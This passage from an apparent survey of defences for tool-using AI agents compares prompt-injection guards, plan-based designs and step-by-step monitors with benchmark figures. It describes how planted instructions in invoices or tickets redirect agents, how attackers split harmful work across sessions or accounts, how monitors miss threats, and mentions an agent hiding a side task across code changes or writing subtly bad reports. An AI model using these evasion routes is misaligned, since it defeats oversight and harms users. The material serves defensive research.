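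A call to an expected tool can still contain a harmful argument, so when the tool is expected, ActGuard searches earlier tool results for the source of the address, link or command and sends the text it finds to the verifier. Without this step, attack success on one group of tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5%.

Wang and colleagues used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 ordinary tasks and 560 attacks in which agents sometimes have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 51.07% to 2.14%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The average time per task roughly doubled, from 54 to 106 seconds.

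ActGuard relies on more than the user's request. The agent predicts which tools it will use next after reading everything so far, including any planted text, and the verifier has to judge outside text by its content. The verifier's instructions are to accept a payment account that appears in a bill the user wants to pay. This is sensible, but it means the verifier cannot determine whether the account is correct.

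### Testing what caused a call

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether outside text caused the agent to propose a call. It reruns the agent instead of asking it, because a misled agent can invent a justification. The second run uses the same history, but another model has rewritten the tool results to keep the facts while making them less able to direct the agent. For example, an instruction to send a report becomes a neutral remark that, according to the text, someone should send it. AttriGuard allows the original call if the agent proposes an equivalent one in the second run. Otherwise, it blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's task.

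He and colleagues define the quantity they want to estimate as the control effect of the outside text on a call *c*:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the call given the original tool results, and p₀(c) is its probability if those results supplied facts but no direction. A large value means the outside text was steering the agent. These probabilities are usually unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard checks only whether the agent still makes the call in the second run.

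The agent uses the original text to carry out the task. When He and colleagues had it use the rewritten text instead, it completed 61.76% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.59%, because rewriting can lose details that the task needs.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four standard kinds of attack to zero. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on average 16.89% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.48% against Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, Llama completed 54.35% of ordinary tasks, down from 59.78%, while Gemini completed more than before. Each task took about three times as long.

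In another test by He and colleagues, an automated attacker that knew the defence made up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.56% of cases against AttriGuard with Gemini and 9.84% with Llama, compared with 25% to 82% against the other defences tested in the same way. AttriGuard is clearly harder to defeat than the others, but the zero success rate of standard attacks overstates its protection against a determined attacker.

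### Checking who or what a call reaches

All of these defences guard against outside text, but an agent can also take the wrong value from a source the company trusts. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check on provenance, the record of where a value came from, would accept that address because the directory is trustworthy, even though the user never asked to send the summary to the legal team.

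Their system, IntentFlow, turns the request into an "intent contract", a list of what the user authorised, such as the action, the recipient and the file. It then checks each argument that determines whom or what a call can reach. Such an argument is safe only if both conditions hold:

safe(v) = the request authorises v AND the source of v is allowed for this argument

IntentFlow uses a hand-written directory to translate phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. If it can't resolve a phrase, it blocks the call or asks the user, depending on its settings.

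Ameur and colleagues built 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from a trusted source. A check on provenance alone let all 50 through, while IntentFlow stopped them all and allowed all 50 harmless counterparts. In a broader set of 200 attacks, provenance alone let through 50.5% and IntentFlow 12.0%. All 24 attacks that got past IntentFlow changed the content of a message, event or file, but not its destination. IntentFlow mainly checks destinations, so it can let an agent send harmful content to an authorised recipient.

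The results depend on information that a real company wouldn't have. The benchmark supplied a correct intent contract for each request and, in most of the tests, labelled the documents that contained planted text. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the contracts instead, none of 400 decisions changed, but Ameur and colleagues note that their test requests were not hard to interpret. Each tool also came with a list of which arguments determine its reach. When the researchers tried to infer these lists for tools from other companies, they missed 25.9% of the arguments, and IntentFlow would skip its strictest check on each one they missed.

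In the support-desk case, IntentFlow would block the upload if the manager had never mentioned the folder, even if an administrator had approved it. If the manager had authorised uploads to partners and the directory linked that phrase to the folder, the upload would pass. IntentFlow would not check whether this partner needed the whole customer list.

| Defence | Test | Attack success, without and with the defence | Effect on legitimate work |
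|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard | InjecAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Direct harm: 56.90% → 0%; data theft: 88.67% → 0% | False alarms in 0.97% and 3.28% of harmless cases |
| ActGuard | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 51.07% → 2.14% | Tasks completed: 46.67% → 48.33% |
| ActGuard | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.36% → 0% | Tasks completed: 70.00% → 60.00% |
| AttriGuard | AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.48% → 0% | Tasks completed: 59.78% → 54.35% |
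| IntentFlow | 200 synthetic attacks, with the calls fixed in advance | 100% → 12.0% | Blocked none of 200 matched tasks and 4 of 50 harder ones |

The rows can't be used to rank the four defences, because the attacks, agents and measures all differ. But the two ActGuard results show how much a defence's value depends on the model it protects. Half the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, so ActGuard helped a great deal, with no apparent downside. Nearly all of them failed against the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash even without ActGuard, and adding it reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed from 42 to 36 out of 60. A developer with a strong model would be giving up some completed tasks for protection against the few attacks that remain, which may still be worthwhile if one of them could leak a customer database.

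### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

PlanGuard lets the agent choose its own steps and checks them against a reference plan. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is stricter and makes the agent follow the plan. It plans from the user's request alone, writes the plan as code and tracks where each piece of information came from. An email can supply a value, such as an amount to pay, but it can't add a step.

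Writing the plan before the agent reads anything, as CaMeL does, is very secure but very restrictive. In the AgentDojo tests by He and colleagues, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 38.04% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 57.61% without a defence. The average time per task rose from 11 to 165 seconds. In the AgentDyn tests by Wang and colleagues, CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of three models. No attack succeeded there either, but this is weak evidence of security because an agent that completes no tasks is also unlikely to do what an attacker wants. Both teams were promoting rival defences, but both found that a plan written in advance can't respond to what the agent reads.

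*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) proves what such designs can guarantee. Its main theorem holds no matter which instructions the model obeys, whereas benchmarks test particular attacks on particular models. The theorem compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but reads outside text only as data and never obeys it. The real agent has "relative integrity" if anything outside text can make it do is something the reference agent could also do, given the same trusted input and some outside text.

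In Dongol's example, an agent's task is to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The real agent obeys any instructions in the invoice.

| What the invoice says | What the real agent does | Could the reference agent do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Pays Bob | Yes |
| Change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Yes, if an invoice named Mallory as the payee |
| Also pay Mallory £1,000 | Makes two payments | No, because the plan contains one payment |
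| Delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays Bob and deletes the email | No, because the plan deletes nothing |

Relative integrity rules out the last two cases but allows the payment to Mallory. The user told the agent to use the payment details on the invoice, so anyone who could write the invoice could already choose the payee. The weakness is in the plan, so Dongol proposes improving it, for example by letting the agent pay only the user's contacts.

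Integrity concerns what an agent does, while a second property, relative security, concerns what it reveals. An agent can have either without the other. In a model of an AgentDojo attack, a bill made a banking agent also pay an attacker, which broke integrity but leaked nothing. In a model of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the agent leaked the user's data through an ordinary request that it would have made anyway, which broke relative security but not integrity. The strictest property, relative robustness, requires the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both what the real agent does and what it reveals.

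The main theorem covers a "fence". As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call. If no trusted input restores those tools, the agent has all three properties, for every plan and however gullible the model. Dongol checked the proofs with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step. The paper also gives verdicts on small example agents with common defences, on the assumption that the model may obey anything it reads:

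| Defence | No new leaks | No new actions | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the risky tools by the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withdraw them later | No | No | No |
| Allow only listed arguments | Yes | No | No |
| Ask the user to approve a tool | No | No | No |
| Ask the user to approve the exact call | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | No | No | No |
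| Let a model without tools read untrusted text and answer questions about it | No | Yes | No |
| Do the same, and block answers based on secrets from leaving | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdict on exact approval assumes that the model eventually stops obeying planted instructions and that the user refuses bad tool calls. Anthropic's study of paid testers suggests that many people wouldn't refuse them.

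A fence blocks legitimate actions as well as harmful ones. The fence that stops the second payment also stops the agent from paying the legitimate bill, because it withdraws the payment tool once the agent has read the bill. A list of approved payees would allow the legitimate payment, but it would not prevent a second payment to someone on the list. On the support desk, a fence would let the agent read tickets but not act on them with any tool that could do damage.

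In one of Dongol's cases, a plan leaves too much to the model. A customer-service agent reads an email and asks a model whether it contains the right customer credential. If a single false email can persuade the model whichever customer it is asked about, the sender can get any customer's order details without knowing a credential. The agent then passes the separate tests for leaks and actions but fails the combined one. The fix is to have the model extract the credential and ordinary code compare it with the record. The same approach would suit the support desk, where a model could read the partner's name in a ticket and code could check whether that partner is entitled to the file.

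### Changing the plan without reading the reports

An agent that can't revise its plan will fail whenever something unexpected happens. But if an orchestrator revises its plan after reading free-text reports from sub-agents, an attacker can use those reports to influence the plan. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a design meant to allow replanning without showing the planner that text. A sub-agent that fails must choose its reason from a fixed list, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted". The planner receives only these labels, the user's task, the plan and other trusted records.

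The planner can then repair the plan in seven ways: repeat a step, reword it, change its permissions, give it to another agent, insert a step, remove one, or change which outputs a step receives. It can't alter finished work. The orchestrator accepts the new plan only if it complies with the policies for the task and for each agent, and the user has to approve any capability the task policy leaves out.

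Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark called Cintra, with 14 tasks that agents can't fully plan in advance and 14 goals for a malicious sub-agent. They tested each system on 820 attacks and 70 ordinary runs. Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply, had no added defence. ControlValve, an earlier defence, derives its rules from the task before work begins. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Sol.

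| System | Attacks blocked | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 91.4% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Kaer | 92.3% | 64.3% |

The two versions of Kaer differ only in the information the planner receives about a failure, so the fixed labels account for the rise from 75.7% to 92.3%. They also appear to account for the ten-point drop in completed work. Kaer could solve 8 of the 14 tasks reliably, and most of the others depended on details that no label could express, such as where an agent had found the data. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kaer was still the most secure system but completed only 41.4% of ordinary runs, fewer than ControlValve.

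Kaer protects the planner, but sub-agents still pass results to one another, and most of the attacks that succeeded with the two GPT-5.6 models used this route. Mallick and colleagues added a model that checks whether each result satisfies its instruction and reports any problem to the planner as a fixed label. When the malicious agent always reported success, the check raised the share of attacks blocked from 86.6% to 96.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and had little effect on ordinary work.

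### When the harm is in the request

All of these defences assume that the user is trustworthy. If the support manager is stealing the customer list and specifies the export, the file and the destination in the request, PlanGuard's planner will put those calls in its reference set. The agent's calls will match the set exactly, so they will run without reaching the second model. They will pass IntentFlow's check because the manager authorised the folder, and AttriGuard's because they survive its second run. A user can also split a harmful goal across several requests, so that the monitor compares the agent's actions with requests that each look innocent.

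Rules that override the request, like the ones in auto mode, could stop some of this, but also comparing the call with the manager's request would not stop any more of it.

Checking actions against the user's request is better suited to catching overeager actions, because the user never asked for them. IntentFlow's 50 attacks with trusted but unauthorised values come closest to testing this, since they need no planted instruction. The other defences look for the influence of planted text or were tested only on malicious content, so their results provide little evidence about an agent that oversteps on its own initiative.

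A model with its own aims would fall somewhere in between. It could not easily send a file to a destination the request ruled out, but if the user asked for a report, it could write a subtly bad one and the call would still match the request.

### When the request leaves the decision to someone else

People use agents partly to avoid specifying every detail, and a vague request gives a monitor little to compare the agent's actions against. Ameur and colleagues tested IntentFlow on 30 legitimate requests for which it often couldn't work out the intended database or web address. It allowed only 14 of them, but allowed 28 when it asked the user about the unclear cases. That result depends on the user always answering correctly, and frequent questions would recreate the approval fatigue that led Anthropic to build auto mode.

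Some requests leave the agent's actions entirely up to the contents of outside text. He and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to "Complete the to-do list in this file" when an attacker can edit the file. If the attacker added an item, the agent would be doing what the user asked by completing it. The researchers consider such cases outside the scope of their defence and removed them from their AgentDojo test, along with attacks that involved no tool. The two groups together made up 62 of 944 attacks.

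That small share may understate the problem for a support desk, where following outsiders' instructions is most of the job. Customers ask for refunds, address changes or copies of invoices, and the manager expects the agent to comply. He et al. would still count an attack as within scope if the user had left only part of the decision to the outside text. For example, if a manager lets ticket writers choose which of two colleagues should receive a message, a ticket that redirects it to a third person exceeds that permission. But the instruction to send partners whatever they need lets whoever wrote the ticket choose both the file and the recipient.

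ActGuard's results on AgentDyn suggest that a monitor can accommodate legitimate third-party instructions better than a fixed plan can. It does this by judging the outside text, which brings back the problem of telling genuine business requests from false ones. The manager could reduce that problem by stating what each kind of sender may request. For example, customers may change their own address, and listed partners may receive their own monthly figures. The monitor could then check each call against these rules and a reliable record of who sent the ticket. For the planted ticket, it would find that no outsider may receive the full customer list.

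## The case for judging the whole sequence of actions

A support manager who wants to steal the customer list could ask an AI agent to export it on Monday and upload the file on Thursday. Each action would match its request, so a monitor that compares actions with requests would allow both. A monitor that kept a record of Monday's export could identify Thursday's file as the full customer list.

Some researchers therefore think a monitor should judge each action together with the actions before it. This approach doesn't require an honest user or written reasoning from the agent, though a monitor can use the request and the reasoning if it has them. It suits agents that act in very small steps. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reports that monitors caught malicious tasks by agents operating a computer less often than they caught ordinary malicious prompts, probably because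 a single low-level action lacks the context that would reveal harm.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose an agent takes six steps, and each step is 1.5 times as likely under a harmful purpose as under a harmless one. A step might appear in 30% of harmful tasks and 20% of harmless ones, for example. Nobody would block an agent for taking one such step. But suppose the steps are independent, meaning that once the purpose is fixed, one step gives no information about whether the others will appear. The ratios then multiply:

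1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4

The probability of harm also depends on how common harmful tasks are to begin with. If there is one for every 1,000 harmless tasks, Bayes' rule multiplies those prior odds by the ratio:

odds of harm = (1 / 1,000) × 11.4 = 11.4 / 1,000

probability of harm = 11.4 / (1,000 + 11.4) ≈ 1.1%

The probability that the task is harmful has risen from 0.15% after a single step to 1.1% after six, so the evidence has grown a lot. But a company that stopped every task with these six steps would still interrupt about 88 harmless tasks for each harmful one. The odds would become roughly even only after seventeen such steps. After six, the probability may justify a cheap extra check, such as a review by a second model, but it is far too low to justify blocking the task.

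Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that compresses a file is usually about to store or send it, so the upload adds little evidence beyond the compression. If the first step always led to the other five, whatever the agent's purpose, all six together would have a ratio of only 1.5, the same as the first step alone.

Connections between steps can also make the evidence much stronger. Suppose agents read files containing passwords in 10% of tasks and post to outside channels in 10%, whether or not the task is harmful. Neither step alone is evidence of harm. But if text from a password file reaches an outside channel in 5% of harmful tasks and only 0.01% of harmless ones, that connection is 500 times as likely in a harmful task, and seeing it raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 33%. A monitor that scored the two steps separately and added the scores would miss it. To catch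 it, the monitor needs a record of how the result of one step feeds into the next.

Pramod and colleagues tested how much memory helps monitors on split tasks. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while two that read everything so far caught 94% and 96%. If there were one harmful conversation per 1,000 harmless ones, the monitors with memory would raise about 105 false alarms for each harmful conversation they caught, down from about 128 without memory.

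The flags also tended to come too early. Even the best monitor raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal in only about half of the harmful conversations. Nearly all the mistimed flags came before that commitment, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. A security team may welcome an early warning, but a monitor that blocks the agent at that point acts before most of the evidence is available.

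### Keeping notes instead of the whole record

Memory is expensive if the monitor rereads the entire conversation before every action, because the total amount of reading grows with the square of the number of steps. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, describe ShadowMem, which keeps short security notes instead. One small model, Qwen3-4B, plays two roles. As the memory manager, it updates the notes after each step, and as the judge, it approves or rejects the next action:

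mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

decision = J(aₜ, mₜ)

Here mₜ is the current set of notes, sₜ₋₁ is the latest step with its result and any new user message, and aₜ is the action awaiting approval. The judge reads the notes and the action but not the original record. The notes cover what the user seems to want, any security concerns, and whether the steps resemble a known attack pattern.

In one test, a user asked an agent to find a strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to them. Each step was routine office work. The notes recorded that the document was confidential, and then that the contact worked for a possible competitor. The judge approved the search and the lookup but rejected the email.

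Wang and colleagues trained both roles by reinforcement learning on 276 tasks. The judge earned a reward for each correct decision. The memory manager also earned credit for later decisions, since a detail that seems unimportant now may matter several steps later:

reward for mₜ = c(t) + γ·c(t+1) + γ²·c(t+2) + …

The value c(k) is 1 if the judge decided correctly at step k and 0 otherwise. With γ set to 0.25, a correct decision two steps later added a sixteenth as much as an immediate one. The table compares ShadowMem with simpler versions of itself on attacks that a malicious user split into harmless-looking tool calls.

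| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – |
| Judge reading the full record, untrained | 62.5% | 79.2% | 12,900 |
| Judge reading the full record, trained | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Notes and judge, untrained | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Notes and judge, both trained (ShadowMem) | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

The untrained version with notes stopped every attack by rejecting everything. After training, the notes were more useful than the full record and took less compute to process, at least for a model this small.

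The test was small. At most 41 malicious and 18 ordinary tasks were left after training, and the reported percentages are consistent with two successes in 24 attacks. If so, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 27%. The attacks were also short, averaging 3.4 turns in the full collection and never exceeding 24, whereas a coding agent can make hundreds of calls for one request.

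Shorter notes save money but can lose evidence. When Wang and colleagues doubled the penalty for long notes, attack success rose from 8.3% to 20.8% and the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. Agents lost their users' instructions during compaction because of the same weakness. ShadowMem has an advantage over an agent's own summaries because its training rewards keeping security details, whereas those summaries are meant to help the agent finish the job.

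ShadowMem did better against prompt injections. On banking and messaging tasks with three older models, five kinds of injection succeeded 0.4% of the time on average. The agents completed 73.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74.8% without a defence. The user's request was honest in these tests, so the notes contained a reliable statement of the goal to compare with the planted text.

### Guards that read the history before each call

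TS-Guard and StepGuard are small language models that judge one proposed tool call at a time, using the user's request, the history of actions and results, and descriptions of the available tools.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes TS-Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write a short analysis and then answer three questions: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an injection, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. During reinforcement learning, each wrong answer reduced the reward by a third of the maximum. Training on all three questions produced fewer false alarms than training on the safety rating alone.

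*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) focused on the examples used to train a guard model. The researchers generated groups of runs that begin identically and then diverge. In one run the agent takes an unsafe action, in another it refuses, and in a third it recognises the danger and finds a safe way to continue. A separate harmless run uses the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous. The guard, which has 4 billion parameters, was trained on 3,000 worked examples and then on 4,000 more by reinforcement learning, which gave extra weight to safe or unsafe cases, depending on which the guard was getting wrong more often.

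| Guard | Test | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | Steps from AgentHarm | 97.0% | about 46% |
| TS-Guard | Steps from Agent Security Bench | 93.9% | about 4% |
| TS-Guard | Steps from AgentDojo | 89.5% | about 7% |
| StepGuard | Existing benchmarks combined | 86.4% | 21.6% |
| StepGuard | 100 complete runs labelled by people | 88% | 24% |

Mou and colleagues did not publish TS-Guard's false alarm rates, but the rates can be calculated from its accuracy and recall, with controversial calls counted as harmful. On AgentHarm, TS-Guard caught almost every harmful step, partly because it also flagged nearly half of the safe ones.

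False alarms accumulate over a long task, just as evidence does. On AgentDojo, TS-Guard wrongly flags 7.4% of harmless calls. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one call in about 37% of harmless six-call tasks.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. Mou and colleagues sent TS-Guard's analysis back to the agent so it could choose another action. Under attack on AgentDojo, a GPT-4o agent completed 42.8% of its users' tasks this way, compared with 20.8% when a different framework used TS-Guard to end the run at the first flag. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time with either method.

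StepGuard also returns feedback to the agent. It cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 25.1% to 1.2% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed, and each check took about 0.6 seconds. On AgentDyn, which includes legitimate third-party instructions, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but task completion also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%.

StepGuard's remaining mistakes suggest that a guard can read the whole history and still fail to connect the steps. Zheng and colleagues examined all 575 of its errors on the benchmarks. They found 268 misses, 47 of which involved a risk that built up over several steps. The other 307 errors were false alarms, including 134 raised by harmless uses of sensitive tools, an error that the matched training examples were meant to prevent.

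### Holding back effects until the end

A monitor that has to decide before each call can't judge the whole sequence, because the later steps haven't happened yet. It must either allow an ambiguous first step or block it on weak evidence. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by letting the agent work while delaying the effects of its actions.

Their system, Cordon, borrows the transaction from database design, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. When the agent edits or deletes files, Cordon makes the changes in a private copy of the workspace. The agent can read its own edits there, but the real files stay as they were. Messages and other actions that reach the outside world wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce later ones. At the end, it checks the whole group and lets it take effect only under this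 condition:

commit → valid(T, C) AND staged(E) AND recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, and C combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. The outside effects E must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must be able to reverse the file writes W and deletions D. If the check fails, Cordon discards the private copy and cancels the outgoing messages.

Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message to the team. Reading logs and notifying colleagues are both expected. A filter that searches the message for the key may find nothing, because the summary has changed the wording. Cordon records that the message came from a source containing a secret, so it can hold the message back. A running total of separate scores would miss this connection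 between steps.

In a test of 45 risky workflows, an agent without protection caused the harmful effect every time. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as checks on individual calls and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 in time and detected another 5 afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. But Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score is little evidence that Cordon would stop harm its rules don't describe.

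The workflows took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the tester approved every risky action, an increase of about 23%. When the tester rejected the risky actions, the workflows took 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped sooner. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, runs with Cordon were about a quarter shorter than those without it because the agent made fewer calls to its model. The delay depends mainly on how quickly someone answers, and a busy employee may take much longer than a tester.

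Some actions also can't wait until the end of the task. If an agent needs a partner's reply before it can continue, the company has to release the agent's question and judge the sequence so far, which brings back the problem of deciding with only part of the evidence.

Cordon can reverse changes only while it still controls them. It undid local changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its task in all 15 trials. Once it releases an email or a payment, it can only keep records that help people investigate and repair the damage. Its guarantees also exclude tools whose effects it can't observe.

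On the support desk, Cordon could hold the upload until it had checked where the file and the instruction came from, so nobody outside would receive the customer list in the meantime. The check would still need a policy on which partners may have which records.

### Work spread across sessions and accounts

Even a complete record of one session would not link Monday's export to Thursday's upload if the manager started a new session in between. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) notes that security checks usually start over with each session, while harmful influence can persist in anything carried over to the next.

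*Magnet* (2026) proposes checking each session against a list of capabilities that experts consider relevant to building something harmful. Each session receives a 1 or a 0 for every capability, and a user's overall record has a 1 wherever any session had one. *Magnet* argues that keeping a summary of each session instead would average a rare suspicious item together with much harmless work. A single suspicious session in fifty would make up only 2% of an average, but it stays fully visible in the checklist record. However, a 1 is never removed, so an honest user with years of varied work might eventually look suspicious too.

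*Magnet* links sessions by user account and assumes that an attacker doesn't spread the work over several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) simulated cyberattacks spread over many accounts. A standard monitor caught these only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack.

Their defence gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups it with similar conversations from other users. When the highest scores in a group add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together. This detected the attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitoring and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. The advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew, which may be because more harmless conversations provide more chances for innocent work to look connected.

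Only someone with access to many users' conversations can run such a monitor, which usually means the model provider. An MCP proxy at one company couldn't do it. Comparing customers' conversations also raises a privacy problem, and the method of Brown and colleagues compares everyone's conversations to find a few attackers.

When an agent delegates part of a task to a sub-agent, the record of that task can be split between their conversations, so the sub-agent's monitor would also need the notes from the parent's conversation. Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem only on single agents and leave teams of agents for future work.

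A model with its own aims might also spread its actions over time. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent split a hidden side task across several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, while one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

### When the same steps serve either purpose

A complete record of actions still may not reveal their purpose. A monitor must treat two tasks alike if it receives the same input for both, a limit that Chen and colleagues also state formally. Memory of earlier actions adds to that input, so fewer tasks look identical, but some still do. A consultant who downloads a client's files, compresses them and sends them to a personal address may want to work on them during a trip or take them to a new job.

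Tests of ShadowMem against informed attackers showed this limit. When attackers knew how the system worked, up to 12.5% of the split attacks succeeded. When they could also read its notes and used a strong AI agent to revise their requests, 25% succeeded. The system failed when users made plausible claims that nothing in the record could confirm or contradict. Wang and colleagues describe these cases as barely distinguishable from legitimate use.

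If the support manager has told the agent to send partners whatever they need, records from earlier months might help the monitor tell a planted ticket from a genuine one. If partners had received only their own figures in every past reconciliation, an export of all active accounts would stand out. A new partner would have no such history, so the monitor would need other evidence that the partner was entitled to the file.

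## When more information helps a monitor and when it misleads it

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input because the classifier does better without them. OpenAI found that monitors do better when they can read the agent's reasoning. Both results come from tests, so neither is easy to dismiss. Much of the conflict goes away once we distinguish how much the text could reveal to a perfect reader from how much a real monitor extracts from it.

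### The limit on a monitor that reads only calls

Suppose harmful runs produce tool calls with probability distribution P₁ and harmless runs produce them with distribution P₀. A fixed rule for flagging calls amounts to a set A of calls that it flags. Its recall is P₁(A) and its false positive rate is P₀(A), so:

recall − false positive rate = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of calls. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no calls in common. The rule that reaches the limit flags every call that is more common in harmful runs. A rule that sometimes decides at random is an average of fixed rules, so it can't exceed the limit either.

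*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) states this classical result in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true negative rate. Balanced accuracy can be at most ½ + ½TV. If TV is 0, every rule's recall equals its false positive rate, so every rule performs at chance. This happened in the support desk example, where the manager's permission covered both the genuine and the planted upload.

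Giving a perfect monitor more text can't lower this limit, because the monitor could ignore the addition. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about a perfect monitor that already has the prompt. Adding the chain of thought never reduces the monitor's accuracy and raises it by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about the property of interest beyond what the prompt reveals.

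The difference can be very large. Suppose an export followed by an upload appears in 60% of harmful runs and 50% of harmless ones, and a second pattern of calls appears in all the others. The total variation distance is 0.1. To reach that limit, a monitor would have to flag the first pattern every time, which would interrupt half of all harmless runs. If the company accepts a false positive rate of only 0.5%, the best the monitor can do is flag the first pattern at random, one time in a hundred:

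false positive rate = 0.01 × 50% = 0.5%

recall = 0.01 × 60% = 0.6%

Suppose the agent's reasoning states the harmful purpose in 70% of harmful runs, and the monitor misreads innocent reasoning as harmful in 0.5% of harmless runs. Flagging on the reasoning alone then catches 70% of harmful runs at the same false positive rate, and a perfect monitor that also used the calls would do at least as well. With one harmful run for every 1,000 harmless ones, the call-only rule raises about 833 false alarms for each harmful run it catches, while the reasoning rule raises about 7.

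Both sets of numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If agents stated their purpose in only 5% of harmful runs, recall would be about 5%. If harmless runs never sent files outside the company, a monitor could identify nearly every theft from the calls alone.

### Why real monitors fall short

Xu measured how far language models fall below the limit in a task where TV is known exactly. An assistant that serves several customers states a detail from one customer's record, and the monitor has to determine whether the detail belongs to someone else. In one version, both customers' details come at random from the same short list, so TV is 0 and nothing in the conversation can reveal a leak. In another, the leaked detail is of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, so TV is 1 and a 20-line program gets every case right.

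Nine models scored about 50% on the first version, the best possible result, but averaged only 60.9% on the second. Xu then added a sentence to the instructions asking whether the stated value was of the right kind. Among the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The added sentence made no real difference when there was nothing to find. The models were old, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current monitors may make better use of their evidence. Still, these models had all the information they needed and mostly failed to use it until the instructions told them what to check.

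Anwar and colleagues trace the shortfall in monitors that read reasoning to two errors. The monitor may misunderstand what the reasoning implies the agent will do, or it may understand the action but misjudge whether it is harmful. They expect the second error to matter more with current models, and mention cases where misleading justifications distracted monitors. Auto mode's typical miss, misjudging the user's consent, also fits the second error.

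Longer input can make a real monitor worse, even when all the evidence is still there. *Classifier Context Rot*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the records containing them. Periodic reminders of what to look for helped with obvious attacks but not with the subtlest ones.

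Irrelevant text can also change how a model interprets good evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that could run code and inspect an agent's work. When given a hint that was irrelevant to the correct verdict, the judges reinterpreted the evidence they had collected to fit it. They were deciding whether an agent had succeeded, but an agent's confident account of its own permissions could mislead a safety monitor in a similar way. A monitor's results also depend on how its input is arranged. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) found that organising the input around the agent's behaviours and the evidence for them improved results in most settings.

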